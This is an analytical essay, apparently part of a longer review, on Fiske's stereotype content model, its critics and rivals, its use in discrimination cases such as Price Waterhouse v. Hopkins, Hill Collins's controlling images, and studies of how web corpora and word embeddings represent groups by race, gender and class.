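The link between status and competence remains clear in this test, but the link between competition and warmth becomes weak. In Study 1, neither individual-level figure for warmth was significant at the 5% level. Most students had negative correlations between competition and warmth, centred on −0.46, as the model predicts, but 20 had correlations centred on 0.13.

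Fiske and colleagues suspected that tiredness had weakened the individual correlations in Study 1. Respondents had to give 598 answers, and someone in a hurry might rate the groups she likes well on everything. The correlations were stronger when the later studies asked for fewer ratings, although Study 2 also changed the questions. Even so, a correlation of −0.36 is modest. Either the questions about competition are poor, or people disagree about which groups are warm in ways that don't show up in the averages.

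The researchers acknowledged several problems with their questions. In Study 1, the competence traits included "competitive" and "independent", which overlap with competition. Competition therefore correlated with competence at 0.33 among the students and 0.55 among the other adults, which the model doesn't predict. The correlation nearly disappeared once they dropped those two traits. They also tried repeatedly but failed to measure cooperation, which ought to raise warmth. Respondents seem to have taken these questions to be about how much they depended on powerful groups.

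All the traits on the final scales were positive, because respondents hadn't used the negative ones consistently. The survey gave people no way to call a group cruel, so a low warmth score means only that few would call it sincere or friendly.

The correlation of 0.98 between status and competence raises another doubt, because two different things seldom match so closely. The researchers may have measured one thing twice, especially as they asked both how well educated and how intelligent each group was. The correlation was still 0.98 in Study 2, which left out the question about education, so that question doesn't explain the match. But a correlation this high also means that a group's competence rating adds almost no information once its status is known.

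### Does status come first?

Fiske and colleagues admitted that their correlations couldn't show whether status or the stereotype came first. Experiments with invented groups are better evidence that social position can produce a stereotype, although they can't show how the stereotypes of real groups began. Fiske and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman and Hurst (1990) that described fictional populations of city workers and child raisers. People formed stereotypes of these groups that resembled those of men and women. Cuddy and colleagues report that the principles of Fiske's model have also held for other invented groups.

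The historical evidence gives looser support. Cuddy and colleagues describe how Americans saw the Chinese migrants who built railways in the mid-19th century as animal labourers, neither competent nor trustworthy. After the United States had expelled them, a new wave of Chinese migrants arrived in the 20th century as entrepreneurs and technical experts, and the stereotype changed to perhaps too competent, but still not warm. The group's status and supposed abilities had changed together. But the later migrants were different people with different training, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of status.

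### Why Black Americans landed in the middle

In a preliminary study, respondents rated Black people in the middle on both warmth and competence, which was odd given how much had been written about anti-Black stereotypes. Fiske and colleagues suspected that respondents were averaging two different images, so Study 1 replaced the general label with "Black professionals" and "poor Blacks". Respondents rated Black professionals as competent but cold, and poor Blacks as low on both traits, like poor Whites and welfare recipients. When Study 2 went back to the general label, Black people were again rated in the middle.

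If half the respondents picture a surgeon and the other half picture an unemployed man, the group's average rating will be middling even though nobody has a middling view. This is plausible, but ratings of the group should then vary more, and Fiske and colleagues found no such pattern when they checked the groups in the middle. Individual respondents could still have averaged the two images before answering.

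Class seems to have mattered more than race for these two traits, since poor Black people and poor White people ended up in the same cluster. The two groups may still be stereotyped differently in other ways. Cuddy and colleagues accept that the two dimensions don't capture stereotypes specific to particular groups, such as the notion that Black people are "rhythmic". Some earlier studies had also found that stereotypes of Black Americans included hostility and aggression, which the scales didn't include.

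### Whose view the surveys record

The instructions told respondents that the researchers weren't interested in their personal beliefs. This makes it easier to answer honestly, because reporting an ugly stereotype doesn't mean admitting to believing it. It also means the answers don't show whether respondents hold the stereotypes they report. A Black student who reports that society thinks poor Black people are incompetent may reject that stereotype completely.

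Fiske and colleagues say that when people describe their culture's stereotypes, they take the perspective of its dominant groups. In the United States these groups include White, Christian and middle-class people, who appeared in the warm and competent cluster of Study 2. To check whether respondents' own position affected their answers, the researchers compared White women, White men and members of minorities in 280 statistical tests. Only 8% of the tests showed a difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. In a few cases, minority respondents rated low-status groups as less competitive than White respondents did.

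The agreement suggests that people at different levels of society know the same stereotypes. It would be more convincing with larger minority samples. Among the 73 students in Study 1, for example, about four in five were White, and the researchers didn't have enough minority respondents to analyze men and women separately. The competition questions also asked about "people like me", which invited respondents to give their own views instead of society's. Fiske and colleagues wrote that in retrospect they might have phrased these questions differently.

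### From pity to neglect

The 55 students in Study 4, 50 of them women, reported what each group makes people feel. Groups in the competent but cold cluster drew by far the most envy (an average of 2.58 out of 5), though they drew slightly more admiration than envy (2.82). The warm but incompetent groups drew a lot of pity (3.66) and little contempt (1.70).

The results for poor people, welfare recipients and homeless people fit the table less well. These groups drew more contempt than any other cluster (2.50), as the researchers had predicted, but they drew even more pity (3.39), which Fiske and colleagues called unsurprising in hindsight. So people pity both kinds of subordinate group, rather than pitying one and despising the other, and they also feel contempt for the poor.

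In *The BIAS Map* (2007), Cuddy, Fiske and Glick extended the model from feelings to behaviour. They ran two surveys with 616 people in total, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350. Warmth affected active behaviour; people tended to help groups they saw as warm and harass those they saw as cold. Competence affected passive behaviour, such as whether people associated with a group or neglected it.

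A paternalistic stereotype should therefore bring both help and neglect. Someone might give an old man her seat on the bus and then talk to others as if he weren't there. Homeless people, who are stereotyped as neither warm nor competent, should face harassment as well as neglect. These are tendencies towards groups, and people may treat a particular person differently.

Cuddy and colleagues proposed that stereotypes lead to behaviour through emotions. *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, a replication with 244 Norwegians, broadly supported this. But for each of the four kinds of behaviour, only one emotion mediated the effect, while the original model had predicted two. Which emotions lead to which behaviours is therefore less certain than the general idea.

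### The model in other countries

By 2008, Cuddy and colleagues had reported tests in 17 countries besides the United States. By 2021, the number had grown to about 50, according to *Navigating the Social World*, a joint article by Abele, Ellemers and other supporters of five competing theories. People in these countries tend to see elderly and disabled people as warm but incompetent, rich people and entrepreneurs as competent but cold, and refugees and homeless people as neither warm nor competent.

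Elderly people make a good test case, because many Westerners assume that East Asian societies revere the old. Cuddy, Norton and Fiske collected ratings from students in Belgium, Costa Rica, Hong Kong, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The students rated elderly people 3.49 on warmth and 2.53 on competence, on average. The figures for Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea were almost identical, at 3.51 and 2.54.

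They suspected that modernisation had lowered old people's status. Retirement takes them out of prestigious jobs, new technology makes their experience less useful, and books replace them as a source of knowledge. This explanation would fit the model well, but ratings from a single period can't show that the stereotype used to be different. The respondents were also all students, whose views may not represent those of their grandparents' generation.

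Mixed stereotypes were more common in countries with more economic inequality, according to data in KNOMAD's *Stereotyping Immigrants Inequality & Conflict* (2017), a set of slides from a World Bank-led partnership on migration. The researchers measured how closely warmth and competence go together in each country, which they do less when stereotypes are mixed. This link tended to be weaker in more unequal countries (a correlation of −0.34). In Norway, a fairly equal country, warmth and competence correlated at 0.66, so groups seen as competent also tended to be seen as warm. Finland's smaller correlation of 0.33 was not statistically significant.

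Abele and colleagues suggest that unequal societies have more mixed stereotypes because they have many groups at the bottom, and mixed stereotypes help explain why some of these groups supposedly deserve more than others. In an equal society, they suggest, almost everyone belongs to the in-group, apart from a few outcasts. Conflict complicates this, because the most peaceful and the most violent countries both have fewer mixed stereotypes than those in between. The correlation between inequality and mixed stereotypes is also about a third, which leaves most of the differences between countries unexplained.

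The link between status and competence also varies. *Mapping Ethnic Stereotypes and Their Antecedents in Russia* identifies status as the best predictor of how Russians stereotype ethnic groups, but status correlates less strongly with competence in Russia and other post-communist states than elsewhere. Perhaps people there are less inclined to believe that high-status groups earned their position. Fiske and colleagues had considered and rejected the possibility of such resentment in the United States.

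### A rival model based on beliefs

The surveys gave respondents a list of traits related to warmth and competence, so their answers had to fall on those dimensions. Surveying more countries can't fix this limitation. In *The ABC of Stereotypes About Groups*, Koch, Imhoff and colleagues (2016) ran seven studies with 4,451 participants to try to find out which dimensions people use when nobody suggests any.

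Some participants named the groups that make up society, and others judged how similar those groups were without being told what kind of similarity to consider. They might, for example, put doctors close to bankers based on income, or far from them based on kindness. The researchers averaged the judgments and used them to make a map that placed similar groups close together. New participants then rated the same groups on more than 20 traits, and the researchers looked for traits whose ratings changed steadily from one side of the map to the other.

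Two dimensions matched directions on the map of social groups almost perfectly. One was agency, which in the agency-beliefs-communion (ABC) model includes wealth, power and status, and the other ran from conservative to progressive beliefs. Warmth, for which the model's term is communion, was highest near the centre of the map, among groups with average status and moderate beliefs, and fell towards every edge. In this model, poor groups and very rich groups both seem cold partly because they are far from the average.

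This was a serious challenge to Fiske's model, which treats warmth as the first thing people want to know about others. After Fiske gave a talk at the university where most of the ABC researchers worked, the two sides decided to study the disagreement together. Koch, Imhoff and colleagues published the resulting paper, *Groups' warmth is a personal matter*, in 2020.

The researchers suspected that averaging people's ratings had hidden the role of warmth. If one person rates men at 0 and women at 100 on warmth, and another does the opposite, both groups average 50 even though each person sees a large difference. To check, the researchers asked people in the United States, Germany, South Africa and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu for their own views of local groups. Shared views of how the groups differ accounted for 45% of the variation in ratings of agency and 37% for beliefs, but only 12%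 for warmth. Personal disagreement about particular groups accounted for 48% of the variation in warmth ratings.

People disagreed because they tended to see groups like themselves as warmer. In one experiment, participants named groups they didn't belong to, ranging from very traditional to very modern, and then rated them. On a scale from 0 to 10, a group's estimated warmth was 2.36 if its beliefs were the opposite of the participant's own and 7.15 if they were the same. Similarity in agency had a smaller effect, raising estimated warmth from 3.33 to 5.85.

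These results explain the weak individual correlations of 2002 better than tiredness does, although Fiske and colleagues asked how society views each group, while Koch and colleagues asked for respondents' own views. Abele and colleagues report that people who see themselves as low in agency tend to rate low-agency groups as warmer, while people who see themselves as high in agency do the reverse. The contemptuous stereotype of the poor as cold may therefore partly reflect the views of people who see themselves as high in agency.

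When the researchers analysed each person's similarity judgments separately, they found that people did use warmth without prompting, which the ABC side accepted. Fiske's side conceded that people also use beliefs, at least when they judge how similar groups are.

### How many dimensions?

Abele and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for all five theories. It has a vertical dimension, "getting ahead", which divides into ability and assertiveness, and a horizontal dimension, "getting along", which divides into friendliness and morality. Separating friendliness from morality is useful because Fiske's warmth scales had mixed "friendly" with "trustworthy", and a group can seem charming but dishonest.

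The number of groups people judge may also affect which dimensions they use. Studies of the ABC model typically ask about 40 or more groups, which may lead people to think about society from a distance. Studies of Fiske's model ask about a dozen or so, few enough that respondents can imagine meeting members of each. When people judge only two groups, they often compensate, crediting the less powerful one with more warmth and the more powerful one with more competence. They don't if the groups are in open conflict or the difference in status looks illegitimate. A paternalistic stereotype may therefore depend on people seeing the hierarchy as fair.

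Letting people describe groups in their own words avoids the problem of the fixed list. Abele and colleagues summarise studies of this kind by Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, in which warmth was consistently among the most frequent topics and sometimes came up more often than competence. Participants tended to mention ability early and sociability later. People thinking about a new group in their neighbourhood mostly asked about warmth, while those who had to analyse the groups in their nation brought up status and beliefs more often.

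This supports Fiske's choice of warmth and competence, but not the idea that these two dimensions are sufficient. A later review, *Dimensions of Stereotypes About Groups*, lists six dimensions in common use: morality, friendliness, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs.

Researchers still disagree about whether status belongs in that list. Fiske treats it as a cause, arguing that people infer a group's competence from its perceived status. The ABC researchers treat status as part of the stereotype itself. If they are right, the correlation of 0.98 is mostly between two parts of the same belief and does little to explain why people hold that belief. Surveys that measure status and competence on the same questionnaire can't show which view is correct.

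## How stereotypes control the people they describe

In the stereotype content model, stereotypes result from a group's place in society. In 1993, Fiske argued that stereotypes also help keep groups where they are. She wrote that people dislike being stereotyped because it limits their freedom and affects what happens to them.

Fiske distinguished two ways in which stereotypes control people. A descriptive stereotype is a belief about how members of a group behave, and a prescriptive stereotype is a belief about how they should behave. Suppose a company needs to send an engineer abroad for a year. A boss who assumes that mothers don't like to travel may never ask the one mother on his team. A boss who thinks mothers shouldn't leave their children may ask her and then hold it against her when she accepts. She can correct the first boss by telling him that she wants to go, but telling the second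 would make him disapprove of her more.

Descriptive stereotypes can also change how people behave. In the first of two experiments from 1974, Word, Zanna and Cooper had White students interview Black and White job applicants, whom the researchers had trained to act alike. The students sat further away from the Black applicants and ended their interviews sooner. In the second experiment, the researchers trained interviewers to treat White applicants the way the students had treated either the Black or the White applicants, and the applicants who got the colder treatment performed worse. An interviewer who expected a poor performance could therefore help to produce one. The samples were small, but the second experiment separates the effect of the treatment from any difference between the applicants.

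### Ann Hopkins and Price Waterhouse

The better known of the two legal cases in Fiske's article is *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), which concerns an employee whose colleagues thought her capable but not feminine enough. According to the lead opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Ann Hopkins was a senior manager in the Washington office of Price Waterhouse, a large accounting firm, when the partners there proposed her for partnership in 1982. She had played a key role in winning a State Department contract worth $25 million. The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of securing major contracts.

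Only 7 of the firm's 662 partners were women, and Hopkins was the only woman among the 88 candidates for partnership. The firm admitted 47, rejected 21 and put 20 on hold, including Hopkins. When the partners in her office later refused to propose her again, she sued for sex discrimination.

Of the 32 partners who commented on Hopkins, 13 supported her, eight opposed her, three wanted to put her on hold, and eight said they had no informed opinion. Nearly all the criticism concerned how she dealt with people, and even some supporters found her too harsh with staff. But one partner called her "macho", and another recommended a course at charm school. Thomas Beyer, the partner who explained the decision to her, advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely", wear make-up and jewellery, and have her hair styled.

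The firm had accepted men with similar faults. In *Listening to Dr. Fiske* (1990), the law professor Martha Chamallas describes two successful candidates. One reminded colleagues of a Marine drill sergeant, and they found the other abrasive and overbearing. Gesell didn't consider these cases comparable, because the firm said it needed the men's special skills. Chamallas wonders why winning a multimillion-dollar contract didn't count as a special skill.

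### What Fiske told the court

Fiske testified for Hopkins. She hadn't interviewed anyone at the firm, including Hopkins, and based her opinion on the partners' written comments, comments on other candidates, and information about the firm. She concluded that stereotyping had "played a major determining role" in the decision.

Drawing on Rosabeth Moss Kanter's research in a large corporation, Fiske said that people are more likely to judge someone by her group when few others from that group are present. Kanter had put the threshold at about 15%, and women made up about 1% of the partners at Price Waterhouse. Fiske also noted that the firm had no clear criteria for judging personality and gave weight to the opinions of partners who barely knew the candidate.

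Fiske also compared the comments with one another. Supporters described Hopkins as outspoken and independent, with the courage of her convictions. Opponents seemed to be describing the same behaviour when they called her arrogant and overbearing. One partner who had very little contact with her claimed that all the staff disliked her. Fiske regarded such extreme reactions as a sign of stereotyping, even when the comment didn't mention sex. She admitted that she couldn't be certain whether any particular comment came from a stereotype.

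This is a reasonable way to find a pattern, but it can't show what the partners would have written about a man who behaved exactly like Hopkins. Her problems with staff were at least partly real. According to the firm's brief, she once shouted obscenities at a consultant for 45 minutes. Price Waterhouse told the Supreme Court that a psychologist couldn't identify stereotyping without checking whether the evaluations were accurate. The lead opinion rejected this argument as too late because the firm's lawyer had accepted Fiske's expertise at the trial, so the justices never had to decide whether her method was sound.

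### The ruling

Six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed on the outcome and three dissented. William Brennan wrote the lead opinion for four of the six. He wrote that an employer acts on the basis of gender if he acts on a belief that a woman "cannot be aggressive, or that she must not be", which covers both kinds of stereotype. The job at Price Waterhouse required aggressiveness, so a woman there could lose out whether she was aggressive or not. Brennan called this a "catch 22" and held that the law forbade it.

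Hopkins hadn't won yet. Under the Court's rule, once an employee showed that her sex had played a part in a decision, the employer could escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The lower courts had demanded "clear and convincing" proof from the firm. The Supreme Court thought this too strict and sent the case back for Gesell to decide whether the firm's account was more likely than not to be true. He gave his final decision in May 1990 (Fiske, Bersoff and colleagues, 1991, *Social science research on trial*). The firm failed to prove its case even by the easier standard, and Gesell ordered it to make Hopkins a partner. In 1991, Congress changed the law so that an employer who proves it would have made the same decision can limit what it owes but not escape liability.

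Fiske's testimony mattered less to the ruling than its fame suggests. Brennan was tempted to call it "merely icing on Hopkins' cake", because nobody needs special training to see a stereotype in the remark about charm school. Chamallas thought the judges were uneasy with Fiske because she attributed the problem to how the firm was organised. If stereotyping commonly results from having very few women in senior posts, a court has less reason to search for a few partners with bad intentions.

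### Psychologists argue over the evidence

The American Psychological Association (APA) had filed a brief supporting Hopkins. Two psychologists, Barrett and Morris, later argued that the brief failed to meet scientific standards because it combined inconsistent theories, relied on facts the employer disputed, and reviewed the research selectively. Fiske, Bersoff and colleagues rejected all three charges in *What Constitutes a Scientific Review?* (1993).

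They replied to the first charge that Barrett and Morris had confused descriptive and prescriptive stereotypes. People can believe both that women are typically incompetent and that women should be nice, so they can without contradiction doubt a woman's ability in one case and dislike her for showing it in another. This answer is correct, but if a bad rating for a gentle woman counts as descriptive stereotyping and a bad rating for a tough one counts as prescriptive, the theory can explain any bad rating afterwards. To avoid this, it has to predict in advance which women will get which kind of criticism.

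In later experiments by Heilman and colleagues (2004), participants read about people in a job that men usually held. When it was unclear how well the person had performed, participants thought a woman less competent than a man. When they knew that she had succeeded, they accepted her competence but liked her less than an equally successful man. This is close to what happened to Hopkins. Madeline Heilman wasn't a neutral party, because she had co-written the reply to Barrett and Morris, but the experiments could have contradicted her position.

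Fiske and her co-authors replied that the courts had accepted the disputed facts and that the Supreme Court and the APA were bound by them. That settles the matter legally but gives scientists no reason to think the facts are true. On the third charge, Fiske and her co-authors accused their critics of selecting results themselves, and noted that quantitative reviews published after the brief supported the brief's position. A 1992 meta-analysis by Eagly and colleagues partly supports each side. Overall, people rated female leaders only slightly lower than male leaders who behaved identically. The gap was larger when the leader was autocratic, when men usually held the position, and when the raters were men. Price Waterhouse met at least the last two conditions.

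Carson and MacLeod (1994), in *Sexual stereotyping in the dock*, criticised the APA for a different reason. They thought it had lent legitimacy to the view that sexual stereotyping is rare, and needlessly damaged the standing of research on gender roles, by filing the brief and then allowing Barrett and Morris's criticisms to appear.

### The shipyard case

The second legal case in Fiske's article is *Robinson v. Jacksonville Shipyards*, which a federal court in Florida decided in 1991. Lois Robinson was a welder at a shipyard where very few women did skilled work and men displayed pictures of nude women. She sued for sexual harassment and won.

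Fiske testified that four conditions at the shipyard encouraged stereotyping. Women were rare, the pictures and sexual jokes kept the men aware of the women's sex, men decided what to do about complaints, and managers tolerated unprofessional behaviour. The men tended to judge women as possible sexual partners instead of as craft workers. Some of the company's witnesses disapproved of Robinson because she wasn't affectionate enough, which had nothing to do with how well she welded.

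The judge in Robinson's case found Fiske's account sound and credible, a warmer reception than she had received in the Hopkins case. Hopkins's critics wanted her to be more feminine as a manager, while Robinson's co-workers expected her to be friendly and sexually available as a welder. The content of a prescriptive stereotype can thus depend on what a particular group of men wants from the women around them.

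### Praise for staying in place

In 2002, Fiske and colleagues extended the idea of control from individuals to whole groups. They argued that mixed stereotypes are common because they are useful to dominant groups. In a paternalistic stereotype, a group's perceived low competence justifies its subordination, and its perceived warmth encourages it to comply. If people believe that housewives can't handle money, it seems sensible for their husbands to control it. Calling housewives patient and generous rewards them for qualities that also imply deference. The sociologist Mary Jackman had made a similar argument in 1994, that dominant groups use affection to avoid open conflict.

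Envious stereotypes portray a successful minority as competent but cold. Admitting its competence supports the belief that people succeed on merit, which also justifies the dominant group's own success. Calling the minority cold gives the dominant group a reason to exclude it.

The 2002 surveys can't test this argument, because they measured stereotypes but not whether the stereotypes kept anyone subordinate. Research on benevolent sexism comes closer to testing it. Glick and Fiske use this term for the belief that women are pure and delicate and that men should cherish and protect them. Hostile sexism is the belief that women are trying to gain control over men. In a study published in 2000, Glick, Fiske and their colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in 19 countries. Countries with more hostile sexism also had more benevolent sexism, and both were associated with greater inequality between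 men and women. Women rejected hostile sexism more than benevolent sexism, especially in the most sexist countries.

This could be because kindness makes inequality easier to accept, or because women in very sexist countries need men's protection and say so. Experiments can separate the two explanations. Jost and Kay (2005) found that women who had just read statements presenting women as warm and considerate were more supportive of existing relations between the sexes. Becker and Wright (2011) found that exposure to benevolent sexism made women less willing to take part in collective action for equality, while exposure to hostile sexism made them more willing. The effect of hostile sexism suggests that open contempt can be a poor means of control because it provokes resistance.

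The effect isn't limited to gender. Kay and Jost (2003) found that people who had read about someone poor but happy or rich but miserable judged society to be fairer than people who had read about someone poor and unhappy or rich and happy. Such complementary stereotypes, in which every group has its own advantages, may make an unequal society look balanced. All these experiments measured attitudes or intentions soon after people had read a few sentences, so they can't show how much a lifetime of such messages keeps women or poor people from demanding more.

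The argument also implies that people will withhold warmth from a subordinate who steps out of line. In an experiment by Cuddy and colleagues, 55 students rated a less competent elderly man as warmer than a more competent one. An old man therefore seems to lose some affection when he copes well. But the functional argument is about obedience, which the experiment did not vary.

If mixed stereotypes help justify inequality, they should be more common in more unequal countries. In 2013, Durante and Fiske found a modest link of this kind in 37 sets of survey data from 25 countries, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *War and Peace and Stereotypes*. But the data can't show whether inequality leads people to adopt mixed stereotypes or whether the stereotypes help inequality last.

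### Is a function an explanation?

Showing that a belief benefits dominant groups doesn't explain why people hold it. Rain benefits farmers, but that isn't why it falls. A functional explanation must also say how the benefit keeps the belief going. Fiske and colleagues gave several reasons why people link status with competence. One is the belief that people get what they deserve, which could provide the mechanism because a stereotype that makes inequality look fair protects that belief. Another is that people infer someone's character from their social position, which doesn't require the stereotype to have any function.

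Alice Eagly's social role theory offers a simpler explanation. People see women caring for children and conclude that women are caring. On this view, observers infer a group's warmth from the work it does, and being seen as warm need not be a reward for compliance. Fiske and colleagues acknowledge that role theory resembles their own but claim theirs covers more groups.

The experiment on fictional city workers and child raisers supports a combination of the two explanations. Participants inferred traits from roles, as Eagly would predict, but did so more strongly after trying to explain why the two groups did different work. They seem to have been partly justifying that division of work.

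Contemptuous stereotypes are harder to fit into the functional argument. Poor people and welfare recipients are subordinate, but they don't receive the praise that supposedly keeps subordinates compliant. The stereotype content model attributes this to their being seen as competitors. A more complete explanation might be that dominant groups flatter people whose cooperation they need, such as wives and servants, but not people whose work they can do without. The 2002 surveys didn't measure how much dominant groups needed each group's cooperation.

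### Controlling images of Black women

Hill Collins also argued that stereotypes justify subordination, but she started from the history of Black women in the United States. In *Black Feminist Thought*, she described several controlling images, including the four in this table.

| Image | Portrayal | What it justifies, according to Hill Collins |
|---|---|---|
| Mammy | A loyal servant who puts a White family before her own | Keeping Black women in badly paid domestic work |
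| Matriarch | A domineering working mother who drives men away and neglects her children | Blaming Black mothers for poverty instead of discrimination |
| Welfare mother | A lazy woman who has children at public expense | Cutting benefits and limiting Black women's fertility |
| Jezebel | A woman with an unlimited sexual appetite | White men's sexual assaults on enslaved women |

The mammy is close to Fiske's paternalistic stereotype, since she is portrayed as affectionate and accepting of her subordinate position. The welfare mother resembles the contemptuous one. Hill Collins saw the matriarch as a mammy who had refused to be submissive, so this image works like a prescriptive stereotype by discouraging other women from doing the same. The matriarch and welfare mother images also create a bind like the one Hopkins faced, because the matriarch is criticized as too aggressive and the welfare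 mother as not aggressive enough. The Jezebel doesn't clearly fit the dimensions of warmth and competence, because her supposed fault is sexual.

Hill Collins connected changes in these images to changes in the economy. Slave owners profited when enslaved women had children, so they portrayed Black women as naturally suited to having many. Once employers needed less Black labour, the same supposed fertility was portrayed as a burden on taxpayers. Fiske's model could describe this as a change in perceived competition, but Hill Collins explained what the competition was about and who gained from the new image.

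### Where Fiske and Hill Collins differ

Fiske's evidence comes mainly from ratings and experiments, which other researchers can repeat and use to prove her wrong. Hill Collins deliberately relied on history, fiction, blues lyrics and Black women's accounts of their own lives, arguing that Black women know things about their situation that academic research had ignored. Her method can uncover an image that no researcher thought to put on a questionnaire, but it can't show how many people believe it.

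The 2002 survey's list included several groups of Black people and several groups of women, but not Black women. A respondent might have pictured a Black woman when rating house cleaners, but the results wouldn't have shown it. Hill Collins held that race, gender and class work together, so the image of a Black woman isn't the sum of what people think of Black people and what they think of women.

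An experiment by Livingston and colleagues (2012) supports her on this point. Participants read about a leader who dealt with an employee in either a dominant or a considerate way. Dominance lowered the status they gave to White women and Black men, but not to Black women or White men. The penalties for being Black and for being a woman therefore didn't add up, which would have left Black women worst off. But the result also conflicts with Hill Collins's account of the matriarch image, which suggests that people punish Black women for being domineering. People may expect Black women to be tough and so not penalise them for it, or they may penalise them in ways the experiment didn't measure.

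The two also disagree about who creates stereotypes. For Hill Collins, elites have the power to define others, and schools, news media and government agencies spread the resulting images. In Fiske's account, stereotypes can arise without anyone inventing them for others, because anyone who sees which groups hold which positions can draw the same conclusions. Both could be true of the same stereotype. For example, many people may infer that the poor are incompetent, while a politician who wants to cut benefits illustrates the idea with a story about a particular person.

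Hill Collins wrote much more about resistance than Fiske did. She described how Black women defined themselves in families, churches, music and literature, and how domestic workers could act deferentially at work without accepting their employers' view of them. Fiske thought people were right to resist stereotypes, but she mostly proposed changing organisations and the motives of people in power. In her surveys, respondents report how society sees a group, so the results don't record resistance.

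### What each account predicts about written text

Both accounts imply that searching a library for insults will miss much of the stereotyping in it, because an affectionate description of a servant can also support her subordination. Fiske's account predicts that writers in an unequal society will use much the same language for very different groups in similar positions. It predicts that they will call compliant subordinate groups kind and simple, but will stop calling these groups kind when the groups begin to compete for jobs or votes, even if nothing else about them has changed.

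Hill Collins's account predicts that Black women will be portrayed as specific characters, such as the devoted Black servant. A researcher who averaged everything written about Black people or about women would miss these characters. The account also predicts that the portrayal will depend on who is writing. Black women's own novels, songs and letters should contain portraits that contradict the stock ones, but these will make up a small part of any collection if publishers and archives have mostly kept other people's work.

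## How training text describes dominant and subordinate groups

To test what Fiske's and Hill Collins's accounts predict about training text, researchers need to read that text, but companies rarely publish it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones seldom disclose how developers filtered their data. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open corpora, many of which draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

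A corpus can favour a group in how often it mentions the group's members, which traits it attributes to them, and whether they wrote the text or only appear in it. Suppose a corpus consisted of a wealthy family's letters from 1900. The letters might mention the cook as often as the eldest son and always call her loyal and good-natured, but the corpus would contain nothing she wrote about herself or the family.

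### How often groups appear

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, used software to find people's names, and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database. The average sample contained about 128,000 mentions, of which 67% were of Western men and 17% were of Western women. Men from former colonies or from minorities such as African Americans accounted for 12%, and women from these groups for 4%.

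These figures cover only people with Wikipedia pages, most of whom are men and Westerners, as Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge. They therefore partly measure who is famous, and they don't show how the text describes anyone. A newspaper that treated men and women with equal respect would still mention more men if most of the politicians it covered were men.

### Which traits accompany them

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, studied traits at the intersections of race, gender and class. Their main analysis used embeddings that software called GloVe had built from 840 billion words of Common Crawl, giving similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. The method has five steps:

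1. Choose 100 traits, the 50 most positive and 50 most negative from a longer list, and 12 words for each group, such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent".
2. Calculate how similar each trait is to each of a group's words, using cosine similarity (which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction), and take the average.
3. Subtract the average for the opposite group. The class score of "kind" is its similarity to the words for rich people minus its similarity to the words for poor people.
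4. Combine two scores. In the researchers' illustration, "intellectual" scores 0.15 towards rich and 0.10 towards men, so it counts as a trait of rich men.
5. Count the traits in each combination, and check how many are positive, warm or competent.

White men were the closest group for 59 of the 100 traits, White women for 30, Black men for 6 and Black women for 5. A trait counts fully towards the closest group even if the others are almost as close, so this doesn't mean that 59% of descriptions are of White men.

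The researchers repeated the analysis with embeddings from Wikipedia and with BERT, an early language model from Google. Adding up the results for each dimension shows which patterns hold across sources.

| Source of the embeddings | Closer to White than Black | Closer to men than women | Closer to rich than poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 89% | 65% | 62% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 67% | 56% | 49% |
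| fastText, Wikipedia | 64% | 55% | 43% |
| BERT, three methods | 72–91% | 33–37% | 46–69% |

White people dominate in every row, but men don't, because BERT places most traits closer to women. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT's results may reflect combinations that people find unusual, since it received the group words together in a sentence such as "This is a rich White woman". The dominance of rich people is weaker still and disappears in the Wikipedia embeddings.

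The result for race also depends on the word lists. The list for White people included "American" because earlier research had found that people tend to equate being American with being White. This builds part of the stereotype into the measurement, since much of the text about Americans in general will count as text about White people.

Charlesworth and colleagues checked the method on 143 occupations for which they had US employment data. By the researchers' criteria, white men were the largest group in 48% of the occupations, but the embeddings assigned them 59%. For individual occupations, the method got both race and gender right 57% of the time, which was no better than chance by the researchers' test. Accuracy was 69% for occupations with a clear majority. The method therefore shows broad patterns better than it shows what people associate with a particular group.

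To compare how favourable the traits were, the researchers rescaled the scores so that each combination had a similar number of traits.

| Group | Positive | Warm | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and rich | 78% | 81% | 78% |
| Black and rich | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| White and poor | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Black and poor | 21% | 21% | 25% |

Class makes a much larger difference than race here, as it did in the 2002 surveys by Fiske and colleagues. The gap for race and gender is small. Of the traits closest to White men, 56% were positive, compared with 48% for Black women. Part of the class gap may arise because "poor" also means "bad". The researchers used 12 words per group to reduce this kind of problem.

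Rich people score high on warmth, but the stereotype content model says they are seen as competent and cold. Charlesworth and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect spreads to others, and note that indirect measures often produce one. The choice of traits could also explain it. The 100 traits were the most positive and most negative available, and in most combinations the percentages for positive, warm and competent traits are nearly identical. Such a test is unlikely to find a group described as warm but incompetent.

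It also can't find Hill Collins's controlling images, because the main analysis scores race and gender separately and then combines them. The researchers recognise this limitation.

### Looking for warmth without competence

*Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) measured warmth and competence with a much larger vocabulary. Paid volunteers rated about 26,000 English words for trustworthiness and sociability, and Mohammad combined these ratings into a warmth score. Mohammad then collected posts on X from the United States and Canada that mentioned a group, and subtracted the percentage of cold words in them from the percentage of warm words. Mohammad scored competence the same way.

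The results look more like Fiske's. Posts that mentioned elderly people scored above average on warmth and below average on competence, which matches the paternalistic stereotype. Posts about Muslims, Jews and immigrants scored low on warmth, and posts with the word "obese" scored low on both warmth and competence. Words for men generally scored higher on competence and words for women higher on warmth, although "grandfather" was an exception.

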